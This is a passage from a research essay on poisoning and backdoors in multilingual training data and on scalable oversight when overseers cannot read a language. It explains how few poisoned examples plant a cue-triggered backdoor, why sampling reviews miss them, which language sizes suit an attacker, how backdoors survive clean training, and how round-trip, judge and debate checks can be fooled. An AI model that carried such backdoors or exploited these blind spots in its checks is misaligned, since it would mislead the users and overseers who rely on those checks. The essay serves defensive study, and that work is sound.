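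The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the set-up. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a different backdoor. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but the backdoor did not take hold with fewer than 750.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Their 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German but could teach a model to answer in German when a cue appeared. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same examples plus 100,000 similar clean ones answered in German on 72% of prompts with the cue and on none without it.

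They explain the effect with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is the sum of two quantities, *t* for the kind of task in the examples and *c* for the cue. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data only tells the model that

t + c = 1

Many values satisfy this equation, and training tends to tie the behaviour to the task, so the cue has little effect when a user asks about something else. Clean examples have the same task without the cue or the behaviour, which adds a second equation, *t* = 0. The only remaining solution is *c* = 1, meaning that the behaviour depends entirely on the cue.

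The share of poisoned examples therefore does matter in this setting, but not in the way dilution would suggest. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when none or all of them were. The attack also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened its effect.

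This is a problem for developers who test each part of their data separately. A small model trained only on a suspicious Hausa slice might behave well, but the same slice could produce a backdoor when it is part of a larger mixture. Clarke and colleagues did not test language slices, so it is unclear whether ordinary text in Hausa or any other language would provide the contrast needed for a backdoor.

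### How much someone would have to read

Suppose a share *p* of the items in a dataset is hostile and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random. Each item is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one hostile item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one item in 10,000 is hostile, a random sample of 100 items has about a 1% chance of including at least one hostile item. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. The probability that a sample includes no hostile items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the proportion of items that are hostile and *n* is the sample size.

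If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *r* of the hostile items they read, *pr* replaces *p* in the formula. The table gives the approximate sample size needed for a 95% chance of recognising at least one hostile item.

| Hostile share | Recognises every one | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

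Reading 30,000 preference pairs in one language would take 6,000 hours and cost $150,000 at the pace and pay of Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators. A reviewer looking only for hostile pairs could work faster, but one relying on machine translation would probably recognise fewer of them.

For small datasets, the developer can have someone read everything. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 600 pairs in an average language, and reading them all would take about 120 hours and cost $3,000. If *k* of the pairs were hostile and the reviewer had a chance *r* of recognising each one, the chance of recognising at least one would be 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. With 250 hostile pairs, even a 2% chance of recognising each would give the reviewer a better than 99% chance of recognising at least one.

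That calculation assumes that each hostile item gives the reviewer an independent chance of noticing a problem. But items made for the same purpose may all look harmless for the same reason, so a reviewer could read all 250 and notice nothing. Clarke and colleagues' examples are an extreme case. They contained no visible sign of the behaviour, so *r* would be close to zero even for a fluent reader, and reading more of them would hardly help.

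Comparing records can reveal patterns that no single record shows, such as the link between *zazzaɓi* ("fever") and reversed labels in the invented Hausa example. But someone first has to work out which labels are reversed, and ordinary web text has no labels to compare.

### Small slices

The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data implies that they may be easier to find in a small language. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be one in 20 million of the 5 billion documents in FineWeb2, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. In a language's slice of 10,000 documents, they would be one in 40.

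A reviewer who read 100 random documents from that slice would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. In a slice of a million documents, the chance would be about 2.5%. Sampling is therefore most likely to find poison in the smallest slices, if the developer has somebody who can read the language and recognise the poison. An attacker might do better to target a medium-sized language, where the poison is a small share of the text and the developer may still employ nobody who can read it.

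Developers often show a model text from small languages more often than its share of the data would suggest, which could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues used temperature sampling, a common way to do this. If *sᵢ* is a language pair's share of the data and *T* is the temperature, its share of training becomes

sᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ sⱼ^(1/T)

If two pairs supply 99% and 1% of the data, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the smaller pair's share of training to about 4.5%. The model then trains on each of that pair's examples, including any poisoned ones, about 4.5 times as often as under proportional sampling. Souly and colleagues counted distinct poisoned documents, so it is unclear whether showing 60 documents four times each would work as well as showing 240 once.

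### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning and preference training on clean data might remove a backdoor that a model learned in pre-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though they found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that a backdoor could survive later training even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.

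Hu and colleagues followed backdoors through three stages of clean training after pre-training. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate with the more effective of two cues was 92% after fine-tuning and 93% at the end. The rate was 52% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The largest model still misbehaved sometimes when poisoned data made up only one part in 200,000 of the pre-training text.

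Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the model misbehaved at least once, so these rates are higher than the chance that a single request goes wrong. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of 93% would mean that about 8% of single attempts succeeded. With the less effective cue, the largest model misbehaved at least once on only 10.5% of prompts.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor in fine-tuning data that made models comply with harmful requests. Later preference training on clean data disabled it. Li and colleagues tested a similar backdoor and found that extra training on refusals reduced its success rate from 56% to 6% in one Qwen model but raised it from 82% to 88% in a Llama model.

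One possible explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor more reliably when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Refusal examples contradict a backdoor that produces harmful answers, but the safety examples in Hu and colleagues' pipeline did not address the computer command that their backdoor produced. This explanation can't account for why Li and colleagues' Llama model got worse, so the model must matter too.

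For small languages, the clean data at these later stages may be mostly in other languages. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the hateful backdoor's average success rate across 12 languages only from 62% to 54%. None of these studies tested in isolation whether clean preference training in English removes a backdoor learned in another language.

### Harmless data that changes safety behaviour

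Training on data that is neither hostile nor flawed can also make a model less safe. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses in English and checked by hand that none concerned anything harmful. They translated the examples into eight languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Tagalog and Irish, and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time.

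The researchers tested the models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30% of the English requests. This rose to 66% after fine-tuning in English, 72% after fine-tuning in Portuguese and 77% after fine-tuning in Hindi. Fine-tuning the larger Gemma 3 4B in English barely changed how often it complied with the English requests, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before.

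Other models became more cautious. After fine-tuning in Hindi, Qwen3 0.6B complied with 37% of harmful English requests, down from 83%. It also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged it.

Translation errors don't seem to explain the pattern. Native speakers checked a tenth of the translations and judged at most 2% inaccurate in every language except Irish, at 17%. Compliance also didn't rise most in the languages with the least digital text. When Hawkins and colleagues tested six models in the language of their fine-tuning data, two showed larger increases in languages with more text. For the other four, any relationship could have been chance.

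The experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters and a fine-tuning setting that changes a model strongly. Fine-tuning in English with a gentler setting still raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English requests from 30% to 44%. The main results don't cover larger models, which may be more stable.

Li and colleagues set out to weaken models by training them on harmless data. Training on a very small set of everyday questions and answers reduced one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 74% to 6% and another's from 100% to 22%.

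A fluent reader who checked every example in either study would have had no reason to reject the data. Developers can detect this kind of change only by testing the trained model, and a test in English alone would have missed much of what happened to Gemma 3 4B in Portuguese. Testing in other languages again requires people who can read them. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers review the machine-translated test requests and rewrite those that did not match the English.

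## What the theory of scalable oversight predicts

Automated checks of Hausa data still need someone who reads Hausa, if only to find out how often the checks are wrong. In *“Unsupervised” Translation as a Safety Problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2020) considered what a developer could do if no such person existed.

He imagines a developer with plenty of text in English and in Klingon, standing in for an alien language. None of the Klingon texts has an English translation, and nobody speaks both languages. A model trained on the mixture becomes fluent in both. To write good Klingon, it has probably learned much of what the words mean, so it may be able to translate. But training it to translate truthfully requires rewarding true translations more than false ones, and nobody can tell the two apart.

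Christiano would accept imperfect translations if the model translated as well as it could and explained where it was uncertain, for example by telling the user that a word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog. Programs can already learn to translate without matched texts, but he objects that these methods don't produce such explanations, may leave much of what the model has learned unused, and apply only to translation. He is interested in translation mainly as an example of a wider problem. Supervisors have no simple way to check what a model learns from faint patterns in a huge amount of data, such as that a business plan will probably make money.

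### Rewarding plausible translations

If developers rewarded whichever translations people preferred, people who don't know Klingon would have to judge two English versions of a Klingon sentence by which one reads better or makes more sense. Two equally convincing versions would get the same reward even if only one were accurate, and a fluent but made-up translation would get more than a clumsy but accurate one.

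*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives three English versions of a passage in Santali, a language of India. One is about the Sarna religion, one about a railway line in Patna and one about children and wild animals. A reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell the real translation from the two invented ones.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compares this to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. On small tasks, work that looks good may also be good. As the work gets harder to inspect, the expert earns more by being persuasive.

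An experiment on translation supports this. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 306 people texts beside one of two translations, either an easy-to-read version or one revised to keep more of the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, ratings did not reliably favor either version, so approval no longer depended on faithfulness, even with the original on the screen.

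### A wrong dictionary that passes the round trip

A model can translate a sentence into Klingon and back perfectly even when its Klingon is wrong, so this test can miss errors, though it needs no Klingon speaker. A small invented vocabulary shows how this can happen.

| English | Word that speakers use | Word that the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| go | ben | ben |
| hospital | tarek | tarek |
| today | mipa | solu |
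| tomorrow | solu | mipa |

The model translates "Go to hospital today" as *ben tarek solu*, which speakers understand as "Go to hospital tomorrow." When the model translates the sentence back, it turns *solu* into "today" and recovers the original English.

The same thing happens with any consistent mistake. If *g* is the model's translation into the language and it never gives two English words the same translation, the model can undo it:

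g⁻¹(g(x)) = x

Four English words can be matched with four foreign ones in 24 ways, and ten with ten in 3,628,800. In each case, every matching passes the round trip of translating into the foreign language and back, but only one is correct.

Suppose a reviewer uses this model to check a preference record that correctly marks *ben tarek mipa* ("Go to hospital today") as better than *ben tarek solu*. To the reviewer, the label appears to rank "tomorrow" above "today", so they reverse it and put a dangerous error into good data.

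Requiring the output to look like real text in the language may not help either. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) studies a method that learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched examples. The method requires that the output look realistic and that converting it back recover the original image. The paper proves that any symmetry in the data, meaning a rearrangement that leaves all the probabilities unchanged, turns one perfect solution into another. If two words were interchangeable in everything written in a language, no amount of that text would show which was which.

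### Evidence from outside the round trip

Real words are rarely interchangeable. If *mipa* appeared three times as often as *solu*, and "today" three times as often as "tomorrow", the model's dictionary would look suspicious if it translated *mipa* as "tomorrow" and *solu* as "today". *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Gruber, 2022) proved for two simplified models of language that translation errors fall as a language becomes more complex and as the two bodies of text have more in common.

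Other evidence connects words to what they refer to. A message dated Monday that mentions "the meeting *solu*, on Tuesday" would reveal the swap. So would a speaker of the language or a second translation program that had learned from human translations.

Christiano's tentative proposal uses a person's knowledge of the world in a similar way. A helper model explains Klingon phrases to a person, who uses the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Training rewards the helper when the guesses are good, and the person then uses the same helper to judge translations. Someone who had been told that *mipa* meant "tomorrow" would guess badly in a text about dates. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the helper could name the next word, or describe a pineapple without explaining anything the text said. The scheme therefore has to favour helpers that mostly explain what terms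 mean, and Christiano had no reliable way to do this in general. He later conceded that he had been slightly too pessimistic about translation, where a crude version of that preference might be enough.

Paradise and colleagues tested a way to judge a machine translator from its English output alone. The translator works on one paragraph at a time, and they then use a language model to test whether the English paragraphs make more sense in their original order or shuffled. If the translations are invented, the order shouldn't matter. They tried this with 15 translators on Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little data, and compared the results with scores based on the corresponding English articles. The correlation was 0.96 across translators but only 0.54 for individual articles, so the test is good at ranking translators but much weaker as a check on one text. It would also probably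 miss a few consistently swapped words, because a story in which every "today" has become "tomorrow" can still have a recognisable beginning and end.

Round trips can also improve a translator that already works. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded two models for recovering the original English after a round trip through six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara. Translations into all six languages then scored higher on overlap with the characters and words of human translations. In Dyula, for instance, the smaller model's score rose from 18.0 to 22.5. Attia and Fikri recognised that the reward could encourage nonsense in the intermediate translations, but a separate language model rated the new translations more natural in five of the six languages. However, both models had already learned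 from translated texts, so they started with a largely correct dictionary, which the Klingon model would not have.

### Breaking one label into smaller questions

The invented Hausa record about the feverish baby illustrates what the main proposals for scalable oversight would involve. Its label marks *Kada ka kai shi asibiti yau* as better than *Ka kai shi asibiti yau*, and the overseer cannot read either sentence.

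One proposal is to break the task into parts that are easier to check. A doctor who knows no Hausa can say whether a two-month-old with a fever needs a hospital. The overseer then has to check whether the preferred response tells the mother to go. Since the responses differ only by the word *kada*, the overseer could do this by looking that word up.

Splitting the task assumes that each part can be answered without the rest. Written *kada* can mean "do not" or "crocodile", and the overseer needs to understand some of the sentence to choose between them. Christiano notes that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. Splitting the task would also help less if the label depended on which response sounded more natural, since no single word determines that.

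Ki and colleagues gave English speakers question tables to help them judge Spanish translations. The tables are a simple form of this idea, because they replace one judgement about a sentence with several about its details. Their advantage over plain back-translation was small and could have been due to chance, and they also relied on a back-translation. If the translation program had swapped "today" and "tomorrow" in both directions, every answer would have matched even though the Spanish was wrong.

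### Debate over one word

In a debate, one model defends the label and another attacks it, and the overseer decides which is right. For the Hausa record, the critic would point out that *kada* turns the advice into a prohibition. The overseer could confirm this without trusting the critic, using a grammar of Hausa or a few sentences with known translations.

Christiano doubts that debate would work for Klingon. If two models debate whether *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success", no single sentence will show which is right. They would have to weigh faint evidence from many sentences, and they might disagree about the other words in those sentences. A model may also be unable to identify where it learned the meaning, just as a fluent speaker can't list every conversation in which they heard a word. Hausa has dictionaries, grammars and speakers, so debates about basic meaning should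 go better. Debates about tone or naturalness would be more like the one over *qapla*.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic puzzles, where software could establish the right answer. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy argued for its solution without a critic. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested, although one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

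Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection, citing a special case that the program did not contain. That judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 31% with one. A single critique worked as well as a full debate.

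An overseer who knows no Hausa would easily meet the first condition, because almost any critic would know more. The second condition is harder to meet. Ki and colleagues' experiment suggests how people might respond to a critic, because one group read a language model's written assessment of each translation. That group changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for people who saw a back-translation. The assessment improved the group's decisions overall, but it seems to have persuaded some people when it shouldn't have.

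Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. For Hausa, someone who reads Hausa would have to label the sample. They also say their results may not extend to tasks whose answers a program cannot verify, which include most preference judgements.

### A weak supervisor and a strong model

Another proposal allows for mistakes in the labels. A weak supervisor labels the data as well as it can, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The stronger model may become more accurate than the labels because it already has the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to draw it out. Burns and colleagues, whose work Elasky and colleagues cite, found that this works to some extent.

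Whether it would work for the Hausa record depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a share *q* of the labels on a group of similar pairs is correct. The reward-model loss is then lowest when the better response's score exceeds the worse one's by

gap = ln( q / (1 − q) )

If the supervisor makes random mistakes and is right 80% of the time, the gap is about 1.4. That is smaller than it should be, but the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. If the supervisor instead relies on a translation program that often drops *kada*, and is right about only 30% of the pairs that contain it, the gap for those pairs is about −0.8, so the reward model learns to score the dangerous answer higher. More labels of the same kind would only make its estimate of this negative gap more precise.

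A strong model might still not learn the pattern if the labels conflicted with its knowledge of Hausa. But it could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, since that lowers the loss. Translation errors are a likely source of such mistakes because the same words tend to cause them repeatedly.

### Testing non-experts against experts

Researchers have also proposed a way to test whether any of these methods works. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes experiments on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. The non-specialists supervise a model using some method of assistance, and specialists then grade the result. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the aim as raising non-experts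 to expert performance.

People who don't know Hausa would judge a few hundred labels from Hausa preference data with a model's help, and Hausa speakers would later judge the same labels. This assumes the speakers are right, or at least agree with each other enough to provide a standard.

The test also has to distinguish supervision from trust. If the model is right about 90% of the labels, an overseer who accepts every label will score 90% without supervising anything. Participants in other sandwiching experiments can draw on what they know about the subject, but someone who knows no Hausa has much less to go on, so accepting the model's answers is tempting. The informative cases are the labels the model gets wrong, which would be about 40 out of 400. If an overseer caught 20 of those, their true detection rate would be between roughly 35% and 65%.

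### When the checker shares the error

The models that translate the data, judge it and train on it may all come from one family. They have probably learned from much of the same text, with the same gaps. If that text led them to misread a Hausa expression, the translation will hide the error, the judge will approve it and the trained model will learn it. A later test by the same judge will not detect the error.

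Suppose a back-translation check and an automated judge each miss a share *m* of the dangerous labels, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checks each miss 20% of the wrong labels and their misses are unrelated, 4% of the wrong labels get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. If they miss exactly the same labels, 20% do, because the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

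Using models from different companies should make their mistakes less correlated but won't remove the correlation. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests came from several companies and still shared many mistakes. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a careful version of this approach. The developers checked translated test questions with an independent translation program, a judge from another model family and two other measures. They used the results to decide what to review first, and say the checks don't replace bilingual people.

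A checker can also acquire a blind spot from its training documents. *INVAR-Agri* tested this on operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 European languages, for the case where one English reader has to check them all. It planted errors in the translations, such as a wrong number or "should" in place of "must", then compared a small translation model before and after training on similar manuals from the same manufacturer.

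Before this training, 87% of the planted errors showed up in the back-translation, and afterwards 67% did, excluding one error type that the study could not measure reliably. For errors that weakened an obligation, the share fell from 94% to 30%. For example, one Estonian sentence had been altered to say that used oil "should" be collected, but the model translated it into English as "must be collected". English manuals often use "must" where other languages use a plain instruction, so the model had learned to supply the word whatever the wording of the translation. The model's score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a developer who chose a back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

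The experiment also trained the same starting model to compare each translation with the English and report differences. This version learned from manuals with planted errors, without human labels, and its detection rate on the same error types rose from 22% to 90%. Sharing a starting model therefore didn't prevent the check from working. The two versions differed in their training data as well as their rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but rewarding a model for reporting differences plausibly works better than rewarding it for reproducing the expected English.

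The trained checker had faults too. It missed every change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N". When the study's author examined 20 of its warnings about real Finnish translations, only one pointed to an actual difference. In the main results, automatic rules replaced the English reader, so how well a person would do with either tool is still unknown. The checker also needs an English original, which a preference record written in Hausa doesn't have.

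### Low-resource languages as a test bed

Christiano's problem is hard to study directly because nobody could grade the answers. With Hausa, researchers can exclude speakers of the language while the overseers work, then ask them to check the overseers' work. Paradise and colleagues did something similar when they scored translators without looking at the English articles and then used the articles to check the scores.

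Preference data in a language the overseers can't read also has an advantage over programming puzzles, because researchers could use it to test whether debate still helps on the vaguer questions that Elasky and colleagues left open. Software can verify a program but can't decide which of two answers is kinder or more natural, so Hausa speakers would judge that instead.

One objection is that developers don't need a theory to deal with Hausa, because they can hire people who read it. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, the developers commissioned professional translations into 109 low-resource languages from native-level speakers, through outside companies paid at market rates. Christiano expects hiring to fail only when models discover things that no human knows. For a language with millions of speakers, paying some of them is probably a better use of money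 than an elaborate debate between models.

That is a good reason not to replace speakers with these methods, but it doesn't make the experiments less informative. Hiring speakers also leaves the developer relying on work it can't read. The *Omnilingual MT* translators needed near-perfect command of one of eight major languages as well as their own, which rules out many speakers. The quality checks the project lists, such as whether digits, line breaks and emojis survived, don't require anyone to read the translation.

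A more serious objection is that the theory is about models that know more than their overseers, and many models are weak in low-resource languages. Even a weak model knows more Hausa than an overseer who knows none, so it still meets that condition. But in Christiano's Klingon example the model is fluent, and the problem is getting it to report what it has learned. A model that explains a Hausa sentence wrongly may not know what the sentence means, and no reward can make it report knowledge it lacks. An experiment could therefore fail because of the oversight method or because the model's Hausa was poor.

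Success might not carry over to stronger models either. Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four kinds of game and found that it failed more often as the overseen model grew stronger.

Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by starting with a language that the model handles well and the overseers can't read, such as Finnish or Vietnamese. They could then move to a lower-resource language such as Hausa, after speakers have measured how many of the labels the model gets right when it has no reason to persuade anyone. A human baseline would also help, like the one in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), in which a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, used reference materials to attempt the same translations as a model. Giving an overseer a dictionary, a grammar and plenty of time would show how much of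 the model's help they needed.
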